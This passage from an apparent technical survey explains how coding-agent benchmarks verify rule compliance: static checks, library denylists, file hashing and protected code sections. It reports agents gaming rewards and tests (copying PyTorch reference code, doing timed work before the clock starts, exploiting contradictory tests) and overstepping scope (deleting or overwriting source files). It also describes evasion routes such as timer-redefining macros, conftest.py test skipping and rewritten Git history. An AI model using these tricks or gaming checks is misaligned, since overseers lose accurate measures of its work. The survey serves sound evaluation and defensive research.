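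The database verifier checks whether the server uses the required database, either PostgreSQL or SQLite. It passes a submission if the code contains at least one sign of the required database and none of the other. Signs of PostgreSQL include an import of `psycopg2` or `asyncpg` and an address that begins with `postgresql://`. Signs of SQLite include an import of `sqlite3`. The verifier skips lock files because they list optional packages for every database that a library supports, so a compliant PostgreSQL project would often look as if it also used SQLite.

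Django, a Python web framework, needed an exception. Its settings file uses SQLite by default, and some agents left that line in place and overrode it with a PostgreSQL setting below. Only PostgreSQL was active, but a text search finds both databases, so these submissions would have been false positives without the exception.

Another verifier covers the object-relational mapper (ORM), a library that lets a program handle database rows as objects. The Python tasks require SQLAlchemy, and the verifier passes any solution that mentions it in a dependency file. Dente and colleagues point out that an agent could import SQLAlchemy and still write its database queries by hand. The verifier also does not penalise a rival ORM, because some helper packages mention one without using it for data.

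The third verifier checks which parts of the project import which others. The prompt requires four layers, each in its own directory. From top to bottom, they are routes, which receive web requests; services, which hold the program's logic; repositories, which read and write data; and models, which define the data. The verifier recognises common alternative names, such as `handlers` for `routes`, and identifies the layer each import refers to. It reports a violation if a file in `repositories` imports something from `routes`, because a lower layer then depends on a higher one.

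The verifier is less strict than the prompt, which requires each layer to depend only on the layer directly below it and allows only services to use the repositories. A route that imports a repository directly breaks both requirements, but the verifier accepts it because the import points downwards. The verifier also accepts a project with only three of the four layers.

Dente and colleagues measured how much harm false positives could do. The verifiers rejected at most 0.7% of constrained runs that passed every functional test, so no more than 0.7% of those runs can have been wrongly rejected. When they set the test score of every rejected run to zero, including runs that passed only some of the tests, no agent's average fell by more than 2.7 percentage points at any level of constraint.

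The paper doesn't measure how often its verifiers miss violations. (These are false negatives, though the paper calls them false positives.) It argues that missed violations leave scores too high, so the true drop in performance as rules accumulate could only be larger than the one reported. This protects the paper's main conclusion, but it doesn't mean that more than 99% of the working servers followed the rules, because the verifiers accept a mention of SQLAlchemy as proof of use and let a route bypass the services.

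Running the server would give better evidence of whether an agent followed the database rule. The experiment already provides a PostgreSQL instance with known login details, so a checker could connect to it after the tests had created users and articles and look for those records. A server that imported `psycopg2` but kept its data in memory would fail this check.

### Making the library unavailable

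A benchmark can prevent an agent from getting a forbidden library instead of looking for it afterwards. ProjDevBench gives its containers full internet access, so an agent can download anything, and only the later code review can catch a forbidden library.

Deleting banned standard headers from the container would not work, because a compiler comes with the whole standard library and its parts depend on one another. Without `<vector>`, for example, `<functional>` would stop working in C++17 mode. Packages are easier to withhold because the agent has to fetch them.

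*Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) relies heavily on this method. In each of its 17 tasks, the agent rebuilds an existing open-source project from a description of its behaviour. It must not use the original, called the upstream project. The task "Tomlparse", for example, comes from tomli, a Python package that reads TOML configuration files. An agent that could run `pip install tomli` would need to write only a thin wrapper, much like the one around `std::vector` in the STLite task.

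The benchmark applies the ban at several points:

- The agent's instructions forbid it to download, copy or install the upstream project. General-purpose libraries are allowed.
- The container can't reach GitHub or other sites that host code.
- A shim, a small program that takes the place of the package tool, refuses to install the upstream package.
- After the agent submits, a scan looks for imports of the upstream project. If it finds a violation, the agent gets one attempt to correct it, without any information about the hidden tests.
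- The hidden tests run in a fresh container with no network. The benchmark copies only the project folder there, so packages that the agent installed elsewhere on the system disappear.

The shim and the scan use a denylist of package and import names for each task, which the agent can't see. Yang and colleagues distribute the denylists privately because public ones would reveal which project each task came from.

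Like any denylist, this one can miss packages that aren't on it. An entry for tomli does not stop an agent from installing tomlkit, a different package that also reads TOML. The instructions require the agent to write the described behaviour itself, so using tomlkit this way would break the rule but pass the check. The denylist can also block libraries that the instructions allow, because an agent can't fetch a general-purpose library that is available only from a blocked site. Yang and colleagues reduce this problem by installing each project's dependencies in advance.

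A forbidden implementation may also already be in the container. Python has included `tomllib`, a module based on tomli, since version 3.11. An agent could import it without installing anything, so the import would not trigger the shim. When Yang and colleagues tested their tasks before release, they found a missing denylist entry and, in another case, a toolchain that included the upstream project. They fixed both problems and now instruct agents not to use bundled implementations, even just to compare answers.

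They found such gaps partly by attacking their own tasks. They combined a working solution with a forbidden shortcut and confirmed that the benchmark gave it no credit. Anyone writing a library check can similarly plant one violation of each kind, such as a direct import, an import in a helper file and a copied source file, and see which ones the check reports.

Restricting the container cannot remove what the model learned in training. Yang and colleagues deliberately took their first 11 tasks from well-known projects that models have very likely seen. They replaced the project names with neutral ones but acknowledge that a model may still recognise a project and recall its code. An agent that reproduced much of tomli from memory would pass the shim, the scan and the offline tests.

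Blocking a library also makes it harder to tell from a compliant submission whether the agent followed the rule. If `pip install tomli` always fails, an agent that ignored the rule may submit the same kind of work as one that followed it. The correction attempt has a similar effect, because the main results list solved tasks, time, tokens and cost, and so don't distinguish an agent that removed a forbidden import after a warning from one that never added it.

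This suits Yang and colleagues, who want to know whether agents can build a repository without the original. A test of whether agents obey a library rule should leave the library installable, state the rule clearly and check the first submission. If the library has to stay blocked, the shim can at least log every refused request. A request for tomli in that log shows that the agent tried to install it, even if it doesn't appear in the final code.

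## Checking forbidden containers, functions and syntax

An agent can break a ban on a container, function or piece of syntax on almost any line of a program. The forbidden name can also appear without breaking the ban, such as in a comment. How well a static check distinguishes violations from harmless mentions depends on how much of the programming language it can analyze.

### Four depths of analysis

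Suppose a task bans the standard containers `vector`, `list` and `map`, and an agent submits this file:

```cpp
 1  #include <iostream>
 2  #include <string>
 3  #include <vector>
 4
 5  // There are few trains, so std::map would be overkill.
 6  using std::vector;
 7  using Row = vector<int>;
 8
 9  template <typename T> struct list { T items[8]; };
10
11  int main() {
12      Row seats(8);
13      list<int> stops{};
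14      std::string note = "no std::map here";
15      std::cout << note << seats.size() << stops.items[0];
16  }
```

Lines 6, 7 and 12 break the rule. Line 6 is a using-declaration, which lets the rest of the file write `vector` instead of `std::vector`. Line 7 is a type alias that gives `vector<int>` the new name `Row`, and line 12 creates a vector under that name. The `list` on line 9 is the agent's own class and only shares its name with a standard container. (Line 3 is a matter for the header check.)

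The simplest check searches the whole file for a text pattern, here `std::(vector|list|map)`. A slightly more complex check blanks out comments and string literals (quoted text) before running the same search.

A third check parses the code into a syntax tree, which represents the code's structure. In the tree, line 12 is a declaration with the type `Row`, the name `seats` and the argument 8. Strings have their own kind of node, so the check can skip them. It reports every using-declaration and every use of a type where the last part of the name is `vector`, `list` or `map`.

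The most thorough check resolves each name to its definition, as a compiler does, and reports every name that refers to a banned container, including aliases.

| Line | Breaks the rule? | Text pattern | Comments and strings removed | Syntax tree | Resolved names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, comment | No | Wrongly flagged | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |
| 6, using-declaration | Yes | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
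| 7, type alias | Yes | Missed | Missed | Flagged | Flagged |
| 12, `Row` | Yes | Missed | Missed | Missed | Flagged |
| 13, the agent's own `list` | No | Ignored | Ignored | Wrongly flagged | Ignored |
| 14, string literal | No | Wrongly flagged | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |

All four checks correctly fail this file, but they give different results after small edits. If the agent removes everything that uses the vector, the file follows the rule. The plain search still fails it because of the comment and the string, and the tree check fails it because of the agent's own `list`.

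Now suppose line 6 is instead `using namespace std;`, a common line that lets the file use standard names without the `std::` prefix. The file still uses a vector, but `std::vector` no longer appears in the code, so the search that ignores comments and strings passes it. The plain search still fails the file, but only because of the harmless text on lines 5 and 14. Anyone testing a checker should therefore compare the lines it reports as well as its verdicts.

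Code that removes comments and strings from C++ must also recognize character literals such as `'"'`, which contains a quotation mark. Otherwise, it treats the quotation mark as the start of a string and blanks out the real code after it. This matters for ProjDevBench's Python interpreter task, because a program that reads quoted text has to look for that character.

A C++ parser can't reliably build a correct syntax tree without resolving names. For example, the line `a * b;` multiplies two numbers if `a` is a variable, but declares a pointer if `a` is a type. Someone who needs more than a text search may as well use Clang, the LLVM project's C++ compiler, which resolves names as it parses. Python is easier because its built-in `ast` module produces an exact tree without resolving names.

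Resolving names requires the code to compile with the judge's headers and settings, and the check skips any code that the preprocessor excludes. The checker should report only names written in the submission's own files, because standard headers such as `<functional>` can use `std::vector`. Any list of permitted types should also include resolved names. For example, `std::string` is an alias for `std::basic_string<char>`, so a checker that permits only the short name may reject ordinary strings.

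Some rules also require a check to trace function calls. Under a ban on recursion, a function breaks the rule if it calls itself or if it calls a second function that calls the first. A checker can find both cases by recording which functions call which and looking for a cycle.

### ProjDevBench's two bans

ProjDevBench checks for forbidden code with a text search, `forbid_pattern_recursive`, which can ignore comments. Seven of the nine rules that use this function look for leftover build files, and only two concern the code.

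The big-integer task bans `using namespace std;`. A text search suits this rule because the words and their order are fixed, and no alias can replace them. The pattern should allow any amount of space between the words and include the semicolon. Without the semicolon, the search would also reject `using namespace std::chrono;`, which makes only the time functions available. Once comments are removed, errors should be rare, and a parser would add little.

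The train ticket task's ban on STL containers is much harder to check this way. A pattern that starts with `std::` misses containers written without the prefix, which C++ allows in any file that contains `using namespace std;`. Lu and colleagues do not list that line among the task's restrictions. A pattern without the prefix finds these containers but also rejects any that the agent wrote itself under the same names. Agents have to write their own containers in this task, and `vector` and `map` are the obvious names.

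The simplest improvement is to ban `using namespace std;` in this task too. Nearly every program that uses a standard container would then need `std::` before the container's name at least once, and the pattern would find it. The extra ban adds almost no work for the agent, but the task has to state it. If the task doesn't include the ban, a check that resolves names is the better choice, and the program is large enough to justify the effort.

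### NeoCoder's bans on loops and other techniques

In *Benchmarking Language Model Creativity*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced NeoCoder, an early benchmark of this kind, to test whether models could find unusual solutions when they could not use the usual ones. They had GPT-4 solve 199 of the easiest recent problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. GPT-4 then listed the techniques in each solution, and the pipeline banned one at random before asking for a new solution. After five rounds, one problem had bans on `for` loops, `if` statements, `while` loops, sorting and tuples (fixed groups of values).

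NeoCoder checks these bans with GPT-4 instead of a parser. GPT-4 labels each solution with the techniques it uses, chosen from a list of 34, and the solution fails if any of them is banned. In a pilot, GPT-4 found 94% of the techniques that a human programmer found. That figure accounts for techniques GPT-4 missed but not for those it wrongly detected, which are the errors that would fail a compliant program.

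A parser would be more reliable for part of the list. Python's syntax tree has a separate node type for each of `for`, `while`, `if` and `match` statements, so a short program can find them exactly. No parser can recognise a "greedy algorithm", because that is a way of solving a problem rather than a piece of syntax.

Some entries need a definition before anyone can check them. The list includes both "dictionary" and "hashmap", although a Python dictionary is a hash map. Python's parser treats both sides of `a, b = b, a` as tuples, so a syntax-tree check for tuples would reject a line that only swaps two variables. Under a loop ban, a text search for `for` would reject `[2 * x for x in row]`, but a check for `for` statements would accept it because it contains none. The task should specify which result is right.

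GPT-4's rate of following the bans fell from 75.4% with one ban to 14.4% with five. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the drop is hard to interpret. Each added ban gives the detector another chance to report a false violation, and nobody showed that every problem could still be solved under the bans. Only 97 of the 199 problems reached five bans. The human solutions the researchers collected almost never satisfied more than three bans, although the people who wrote them had not been asked to avoid anything.

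### VeriCode's linter checks

Programmers already check many rules about code with linters, programs that read source code and report style problems and likely mistakes. In *SWE-IF*, a benchmark first released as Vibe Checker, Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used a linter to build VeriCode, a set of 30 Python instructions, each with an automatic check. They wanted to measure parts of code quality that matter to users but that functional tests miss.

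They started from the more than 800 rules in Ruff, a widely used Python linter, and added instructions about documentation outside the code. They merged overlapping rules and dropped those that rarely apply. Then they tried the rest on Gemini 2.5 Flash with difficult programming tasks. They removed an instruction as too easy if the model followed it more than 90% of the time and its functional test score did not fall. After a manual review, 30 instructions remained: nine on style, nine on logic, six on documentation, four on error handling and two on libraries.

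Ruff does the checking for 27 of the 30. The core of these verifiers is only a few lines long, and looks roughly like this:

```python
def follows_rule(code, *options):
    result = subprocess.run(
        ["ruff", "check", "-", *options, "--no-fix"],
        input=code, capture_output=True, text=True)
    return result.returncode == 0

follows_rule(code, "--select", "PLR0912",
             "--config", "lint.pylint.max-branches=2")
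```

The last two lines check that no function has more than two branches. Ruff returns 0 if it finds no problem. The verifier counts any other result as a violation, even if a crash or a faulty setting caused it, so a tester should look at unexpected failures before attributing them to the model.

The five verifiers that Zhong and colleagues print in full check code at different depths. They also show that a linter rule doesn't always match the instruction the model receives.

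| Instruction | Ruff rule | Depth | Where the check and the instruction differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every line within a set length | `E501` | Text | Ruff excuses some overlong lines, such as certain lines that end in a web address |
| Limit the branches in each function | `PLR0912` | Syntax tree | Ruff counts `while` loops, which are missing from the instruction's list of branches |
| Write docstrings (built-in descriptions of functions) in a given format | `D` | Syntax tree and text | One instruction stands for dozens of small rules |
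| Use `OSError` and not its older aliases | `UP024` | Resolved names | Code that never mentions these errors passes |
| Use `pathlib` for files and not `os.path`, `glob` or `open` | `PTH` | Resolved names | Code that never touches a file passes |

With five instructions per task, seven leading models passed 52% to 81% of the documentation checks on everyday programming tasks, but at least 97% of the library checks. Zhong and colleagues conclude that models reliably follow rules that leave an explicit mark in one place in the code. That is plausible, but part of the gap is probably because the documentation checks are harder to pass. For example, a docstring in the PEP 257 format fails if its first line lacks a full stop, and one such slip fails the whole instruction. The library result is also based on few cases, because only 2.2% of the instructions for these tasks were about libraries.

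The last two rows show a problem that affects any ban. A program that doesn't open files obeys the `pathlib` instruction whether or not the model tried to follow it. Zhong and colleagues reduce this problem by having Claude 4 Opus choose instructions that suit each task. Two of them reviewed 500 of its choices and found all of them relevant and free of conflicts. The review doesn't measure how often the verifiers are wrong, but Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that static analysis makes rare errors in complex cases.

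The `pathlib` instruction can also cause a functional test to fail. Some tests replace Python's `open` function with a stand-in, so the program reads invented data instead of a real file. A program that follows the instruction may bypass the stand-in and look for a file that doesn't exist. The notes to the instruction warn about this and advise against using the instruction for code that calls `open`. These failures may be why the instruction passed the difficulty filter, which kept even easy instructions if they lowered the test score.

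VeriCode checks single answers, so a tester has to adapt it for coding agents. An existing repository may already contain hundreds of violations, and the test should count only the ones the agent adds. The tester can run Ruff on the supplied project and on the submission and compare the reports. Ruff also reads configuration files in the project folder, which can change what it reports, unless it is run with the `--isolated` option.

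### Text bans in GPU-kernel tasks

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs in parallel on a graphics processor. PyTorch, the main Python library for machine learning, comes with fast kernels for common operations such as matrix multiplication. In the benchmark KernelBench, a model receives a PyTorch program and must write its own kernels that compute the same result, preferably faster. The functional test compares the two outputs, so a submission that just calls PyTorch passes, as the `std::vector` wrapper does.

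The rule matters even more when researchers use the tests to train a model. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of that name trained to write kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's language for its graphics processors. The training used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training favours those with high scores. A correct kernel scored 0.3 points plus its speed relative to the PyTorch reference program. A copy of that program would therefore score about 1.3, while an original kernel with one bug would score zero. In early experiments, a smaller model often copied the reference program.

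Baronio and colleagues responded with text bans, and any answer containing the banned text scored zero.

| Banned text | What the ban is meant to catch | Legitimate code that a literal search rejects |
|---|---|---|
| `torch.nn`, `torch.nn.functional` | Calls to PyTorch's ready-made operations | `torch.nn.Parameter`, which only stores the model's weights |
| `try`, `except` | Falling back on PyTorch when the kernel fails | Ordinary error handling, or even a variable called `entry` if the search matches parts of words |
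| `pass` | An empty class that inherits the reference program | A comment such as "second pass over the row" |

The first ban can't work quite as the paper's appendix describes it. The prompt forbids `torch.nn` "except for Parameter, containers, and init", and its example imports `torch.nn`. One of Kevin's best kernels in the paper, a three-dimensional convolution that ran 1.93 times as fast as PyTorch, uses `torch.nn.Parameter` and `torch.nn.Module`, so a literal search for `torch.nn` would have given it zero. Elsewhere the paper describes the ban as covering PyTorch's functional operators, which fits the prompt much better. Anyone who reuses the check should list the permitted names and resolve each name in the code before comparing it with the list.

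The prompt doesn't mention `try`, `except` or `pass`, though all three are banned. This does little harm in training, where removing a common shortcut is worth losing a few good kernels. But in a test of instruction-following, these bans would penalise an agent for breaking rules it was never given.

Checking the syntax tree would remove most of the false positives for `try` and `pass`, because Python's parser distinguishes a `pass` statement from the word in a comment. But the CUDA code in these answers is inside a Python string, which the parser treats as one piece of text. A thorough check has to extract that string and analyse it as C++.

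Baronio and colleagues also found that it isn't enough to check for a custom kernel. In tasks with several operations, the stronger model they used later sometimes wrote kernels for the simple ones and left the computationally heavy convolution to PyTorch, so they tightened the ban on PyTorch operators.

### Tracing whether the program uses its kernel

Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, faced the same problem when they trained GPT-5 to write kernels in Triton, a language for GPU kernels that looks like Python. Their static check requires the submission to contain a custom kernel and to lead to it from the main class. A compliant program might look like this:

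```python
@triton.jit
def scale_kernel(x_ptr, out_ptr, n, BLOCK: tl.constexpr):
    ...

def scale(x):
    out = torch.empty_like(x)
    blocks = triton.cdiv(x.numel(), 256)
    scale_kernel[(blocks,)](x, out, x.numel(), BLOCK=256)
    return out

class ModelNew(torch.nn.Module):
    def forward(self, x):
        return scale(x)
```

The check parses the program and lists its kernels, which it recognises by the `@triton.jit` marker or, for CUDA, by the function that registers them. Starting from the main class, `ModelNew`, it collects every name mentioned there. If a name belongs to a function or class defined at the top level of the file, the check also collects the names in that definition, and it continues until it finds nothing new. Here `ModelNew` leads to `scale`, which leads to `scale_kernel`, so the program passes. If the check reaches no kernel, the answer scores zero.

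This check accepts ordinary uses of PyTorch that a text ban might reject, such as `torch.empty_like`, which only reserves memory for the result. But as the paper describes it, the check would reject some legitimate programs, such as one that keeps its kernels in a table and picks one based on input size. The main class refers to the table, but the check doesn't look inside it because the table is a variable, not a function or class.

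Some problems in the original KernelBench had answers that were constant or required no real computation, so a model could reasonably solve them without writing a kernel. Tehrani and colleagues removed these problems from the version they used for evaluation.

The paper says this analysis enforces that a kernel is "actually launched during evaluation", but the steps it describes only establish that the program mentions a kernel, not that it runs the kernel or that the kernel does the work the task asked for. Programs that pass therefore go to a second check by GPT-5, acting as an LLM judge. Its prompt describes known ways of avoiding the task, such as running a kernel that changes nothing or ignoring a kernel's result, and includes a category for new ones. The judge needs to consider the task as well as the code, because a kernel that only moves data would be suspicious in a matrix multiplication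 task but correct in one that asks for a transposed matrix.

Tehrani and colleagues also give the model a tool that tests its kernels while it works. If the tool detects a forbidden shortcut, it returns instructions for avoiding it. As with Zero2Repo's correction attempt, only the model's first attempts would show how often it follows the rule without a warning.

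## Checking protected files and required build outputs

A rule about protected files is easy to check in any programming language, by comparing the contents of a file such as `exceptions.hpp` before and after the run. It is harder to decide which version of the project to compare against, which differences count, and whether to undo them before the functional tests run. Rules about required outputs pose a different problem, because the executable that a rule describes may not exist until someone builds the project.

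### Comparing a project with its reference copy

A file check has four steps:

1. Before the run, save a copy of the supplied project where the agent can't write to it.
2. Compute a hash of every file in that copy. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file's contents. With a modern function such as SHA-256, two different files practically never have the same one.
3. After the run, compute the hashes of the submitted files.
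4. Match the two lists by path, and sort the differences into changed, missing and new files.

```python
import hashlib
from pathlib import Path

def hashes(folder):
    root = Path(folder)
    result = {}
    for path in root.rglob("*"):
        name = path.relative_to(root)
        if path.is_file() and ".git" not in name.parts:
            result[name.as_posix()] = hashlib.sha256(path.read_bytes()).hexdigest()
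    return result

before, after = hashes("reference"), hashes("submission")
missing = before.keys() - after.keys()
new = after.keys() - before.keys()
changed = {f for f in before.keys() & after.keys() if before[f] != after[f]}
```

ProjDevBench's image codec task allows edits only to `qoi.h`, so a submission passes if `missing` is empty and `changed` contains no file other than `qoi.h`. The rule's wording determines whether `new` must also be empty. The Minesweeper task protects two files, so its check only needs to look for their names in `changed` and `missing`.

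Testers can log file hashes for thousands of runs without storing the files. They can also use hashes to find moved files, because an unchanged file keeps its hash under a new path. A tester who has both copies of a file can also check whether it changed by comparing their bytes directly.

The project's own Git history is a poor reference copy because the agent can rewrite it. An agent could edit a protected file and amend the first commit, leaving no trace of the edit in the history. Lu and colleagues avoid this by keeping the original problem files in a read-only folder and giving the agent a writable copy. The agent can also use the originals to restore a file it has damaged.

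When the agent has to deliver a Git repository, "the submission" could mean the files in its working folder, its last local commit, or the last commit it pushed to the remote repository. In several ProjDevBench runs, agents committed their work but never pushed it. A checker that read the working folder would then check files that were never delivered. It is safer to clone the remote repository into an empty folder and hash the files there.

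### Which differences count

| What happened | Result of the hash comparison | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Git converted a protected file's line endings | Changed | No violation |
| The agent ran a formatter on it | Changed | Violation, recorded separately from other edits |
| The agent moved it | Missing, and a new file has the same hash | Violation, recorded as a move |
| The agent added a file that replaces it in practice | Unchanged | Depends on whether the rule covers new files |
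| The agent edited it and later restored it | Unchanged | Violation only if the rule forbids every edit |

Windows programs traditionally end each line with two characters and Linux programs with one, and Git can convert line endings when it copies a project. This changes a protected file's hash even if the agent never opened the file. Converting both copies to the same line endings before hashing prevents this false positive.

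A formatter can change every file in a project without changing what the program does. An agent that runs one on a protected file has still broken a rule to leave the file alone, but this is much less serious than rewriting a function. Comparing syntax trees can distinguish the two, because the trees match if only the layout changed. Ignoring all whitespace is simpler, but it is unsafe in Python, where indentation determines which lines belong to a loop.

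New files can make a protected file irrelevant. A C++ compiler normally looks for a quoted header first in the folder of the file that includes it. If an agent puts its code in a new folder with its own `utility.hpp`, the supplied `utility.hpp` remains unchanged but unused. Similarly, the Python test program pytest automatically loads files named `conftest.py`, and code in these files can skip any test. A rule that protects tests should therefore also forbid new files that control how the tests run.

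If an agent edits a protected file with the scaffold's editing tool and later reverses the edit, both changes appear in the trajectory. But an agent can also change a file through a shell command or a script, and the command may not include the file's name. Hashing the protected files after every command catches most of these edits. Monitoring the file system also catches edits made and reversed within a single command.

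### Detecting a change and undoing it

A benchmark can copy the original files back over the agent's versions before it runs the functional tests. This restoration answers a different question from the comparison. The comparison determines whether the agent obeyed the rule, while the tests after restoration determine whether the agent's own code works with the original files. Suppose three agents write a correct vector for the STLite Vector task, but two of them edit the protected file `exceptions.hpp`:

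| Edit to `exceptions.hpp` | Comparison | Functional tests after restoration |
|---|---|---|
| None | Pass | Pass |
| Corrects a typo in a comment | Fail | Pass |
| Adds an error type that `vector.hpp` then uses | Fail | Fail, because the code no longer compiles |

If the benchmark only restores the file, the second agent's violation disappears from the results, and the third agent's violation appears as a compile error, as if the agent had written broken code. A tester who wants to detect violations and also check whether the code works should run the comparison first, save its result, and then restore the files and run the tests.

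Restoring files before grading also means that the benchmark doesn't measure the agent's work on them. Yang and colleagues point out that another benchmark, NL2Repo-Bench, restores the reference packaging files and tests before grading. Its scores therefore don't reflect whether the agent can package a project correctly. In Zero2Repo, the agent has to supply the packaging itself.

A third option is to make the protected files read-only. On Linux, setting file permissions isn't enough, because a file's owner can make it writable again, and anyone who can write to the folder can usually delete the file and create a new one with the same name. Mounting the protected folder as read-only from outside the agent's container prevents both. But as with Zero2Repo's blocked packages, only a log of refused writes would then show whether the agent tried to break the rule.

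### Fixed sections inside an editable file

Comparing whole files doesn't work if the agent has to edit part of a protected file. Sun, He and colleagues (2026), in *GPUPhysBench*, faced this problem in a benchmark of 50 tasks that ask agents to write fast physics simulations in CUDA. The agent receives a source file with a class that looks roughly like this:

```cpp
class PoissonNeumann {
    // ===== Fixed =====
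    void  input(...);    // copies the data to the GPU, then calls allocate()
    float exec();        // starts the clock, calls compute(), stops the clock
    void  output(...);   // copies the result back

    // ===== Implement below =====
    void allocate() {}   // reserves memory
    void compute()  {}   // does all of the work
    void release()  {}   // frees the memory
};
```

The benchmark scores the time that `exec()` returns, so an agent that could edit the fixed section could make its program look faster than it is. During development, a GPT model did something similar by doing part of the work for one task inside `input()`, before the clock started, and reusing the result in its timed code. In the current version, `input()` is fixed, and the instructions require all computation to run inside `compute()`.

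After each run, a static check compares the protected code with the starter code, ignoring comments and whitespace. It also inspects the build file, where the agent may change only the compilation flags. The benchmark then restores the original protected code in the agent's file and builds the program in a clean directory, ignoring any compiled version the agent left behind.

Restoring the text of `exec()` doesn't always restore its behavior. C++ macros replace one name with another before compilation, so an agent could write this line above the class:

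```cpp
#define cudaEventElapsedTime my_timer
```

The restored `exec()` would then call the agent's `my_timer` function instead of the real timing function, so the static check also looks for attempts to redefine names that the fixed code uses.

The instructions list the protected parts, forbid changing them indirectly through macros, and state that the benchmark will restore the fixed code before scoring. This is much clearer than ProjDevBench's prompt, which gives the agent full control over files that the README protects. But the agent has little reason to break the rule, because restoring the code means an edit to `exec()` can't improve its score. Finding few violations here would therefore be weak evidence that an agent leaves protected files alone when editing them would help it.

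There were few violations. Six agents attempted each task once, and any violation failed the task. Of the 257 numerically correct submissions, only one, by GLM-5.3 in the OpenCode scaffold, failed these checks. Sun and colleagues also report two submissions from which the agent had removed the fixed sections. The benchmark had nowhere to restore them, so it could not build either program. Both submissions count as incorrect, so the correctness results already reflect some violations of the file rules.

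### When the protected files are the tests

An agent has the strongest reason to edit a protected file when that file is used to grade its work. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures how often agents exploit tests. It alters tasks from benchmarks such as SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench so that the tests conflict with the description of what the program should do. An agent that follows the description will fail the tests, so any agent that passes has taken a shortcut.

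GPT-5 passed 54.0% of the impossible tasks in one version based on SWE-bench. It cheated less in the version based on LiveCodeBench, which consists of short programming problems. The 54.0% includes every kind of shortcut, whether the agent deletes the failing test or leaves it unchanged and writes code that recognizes the test's input and returns the expected answer. The share of passes that came from edited tests could be much lower, and measuring it requires comparing the test files with the originals.

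If a benchmark restored the tests before grading, agents that had edited them would fail, but the benchmark wouldn't count the edits. Read-only tests would prevent the edits, so any remaining passes would come from other shortcuts. The difference between the pass rates with writable and read-only tests would roughly show how much the agents relied on editing. It would probably be an underestimate, because an agent that can't edit a test may special-case the test's input instead.

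An agent that edits a test isn't always trying to cheat. If a test contradicts the task description, a human programmer might reasonably conclude that the test is wrong and correct it. Adding the instruction "Do not change the tests. If one seems wrong, report it" removes this ambiguity, because it gives the agent a permitted way to deal with the conflict.

### Changes that nobody asked for

The protected files in ProjDevBench and GPUPhysBench come with explicit rules. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studies what agents change without such rules. Its benchmark has about 7,400 tasks from 115 Python repositories. In each task, the agent has to write a missing function, delete files, move a function to another file, or run or test a function.

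The prompts average 19 tokens and contain little more than the task, such as which function to complete and where it is. The example prompts include no instructions to leave other files alone, preserve documentation or remove the agent's test scripts. The benchmark therefore measures unrequested changes rather than violations of project constraints.

Three of its metrics compare the files before and after the run. They count runs in which the agent left behind a new file, changed an existing file or deleted one without being asked. Temporary files that the agent removed before finishing don't count as new files. Do and colleagues also excluded cache files and manually inspected the runs in which executing the code had altered other files, such as text files.

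Another three metrics use syntax trees to compare the agent's version of a file with a reference version:

- "Signature" covers the target function's name and parameters. In one run, GPT-5 changed `fib(cv=1, lv=0)` to `fib(cv=None, lv=None)`.
- "Context" covers the code around the function, including imports. It may produce false positives if the agent's solution needs an import that the reference solution doesn't.
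- "Body change" covers the function's code and docstring when the agent only has to move, run or test the function. When the agent has to write the function, its code will naturally differ from the reference, so the metric compares only the docstring.

The table shows results first for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code and then for GPT-5 in OpenHands, an open-source scaffold. Each figure is the share of runs with that kind of change.

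| Unrequested change | Writing a function | Deleting files or moving a function | Running or testing a function |
|---|---|---|---|
| New file left behind | 4.7% / 0.3% | 2.0% / 1.5% | 79.0% / 21.0% |
| Existing file changed | 1.0% / 0.5% | 8.0% / 2.0% | 8.5% / 13.0% |
| File deleted | 0% / 0% | 12.0% / 16.5% | 0% / 0.5% |
| Context | 0.2% / 0.5% | 8.5% / 7.0% | 0% / 1.0% |
| Signature | 0% / 0% | 0% / 1.0% | 0% / 0% |
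| Body change | 2.2% / 59.3% | 30.0% / 38.0% | 0% / 0% |

The 59.3% counts altered docstrings, not altered code, so it is less alarming than it looks. The same is true of the 50.5% rate of "unintended modification of user inputs" in the paper's abstract, which is the docstring figure for GPT-5 in another scaffold, smolagents. The docstrings in these tasks also describe what the missing function should do, so an agent might treat one as part of the assignment and replace it with ordinary documentation. Still, Claude Code altered the docstring in only 2.2% of cases, so an agent can do the task without touching it.

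The metric covers a function's code when the agent moves the function. GPT-5's 38.0% in OpenHands is an average that includes tasks in which the agent only deletes files. In the tasks that required moving a function, the figure was 76%. Some of these changes may have been necessary, for example if the function needed a new import inside its body to avoid a circular dependency.

Most of the new files that agents leave behind are test scripts. GPT-5 in smolagents left one in 81% of runs when the prompt asked it to test a function, but in only 1% when the prompt asked it to execute one. A user who asks for a test may well want to keep the script. An explicit instruction to remove test files would make leaving one a clear violation.

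The deletions in the middle column for GPT-5 in OpenHands look more like misjudgments about which file to delete than disregard for a limit. They all come from tasks in which the agent had to work out which file in a folder didn't belong there. It deleted at least one other file in 66% of those runs, but never did so when the prompt named the file to delete.

In other runs, the agent clearly went too far. Asked to test a function in the boto library, Gemini 2.5 Flash modified two of the library's source files to get around a compatibility problem. In another run, it overwrote a source file with dummy content so that a function would run, then deleted that file while cleaning up. A check for leftover temporary files would not have detected that the original file was missing.

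Do and colleagues then added explicit rules to the prompt, telling agents not to modify unrelated files, to create files only when necessary and to remove temporary files. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average rate over all 11 of the benchmark's metrics rose from 12.8% to 13.0% in smolagents and fell from 18.2% to 17.0% in OpenHands. The rate of unrequested changes to existing files in OpenHands fell more, from 15.2% to 10.7%.

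The paper concludes that prompting is not enough and that agents need more restrictive tools. That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the experiment, which tested one set of general rules on one older model. "Do not modify unrelated files" leaves the agent to decide which files are unrelated. Naming the file, as in "Do not change `compat.py`", removes that decision. In Xu and Wu's experiment with newer models, one specific sentence changed most of the agents' choices.

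The more restrictive tools reduced unrequested changes, partly by making them impossible. One tool replaces a function's code and preserves its docstring. When smolagents had this tool, along with others selected for each task, docstring changes in the function-writing tasks fell from 13.8% to zero. In OpenHands they fell only to 4.0%, from 20.2%, because the agent could still use the ordinary editor and the shell.

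### Required files and leftover build files

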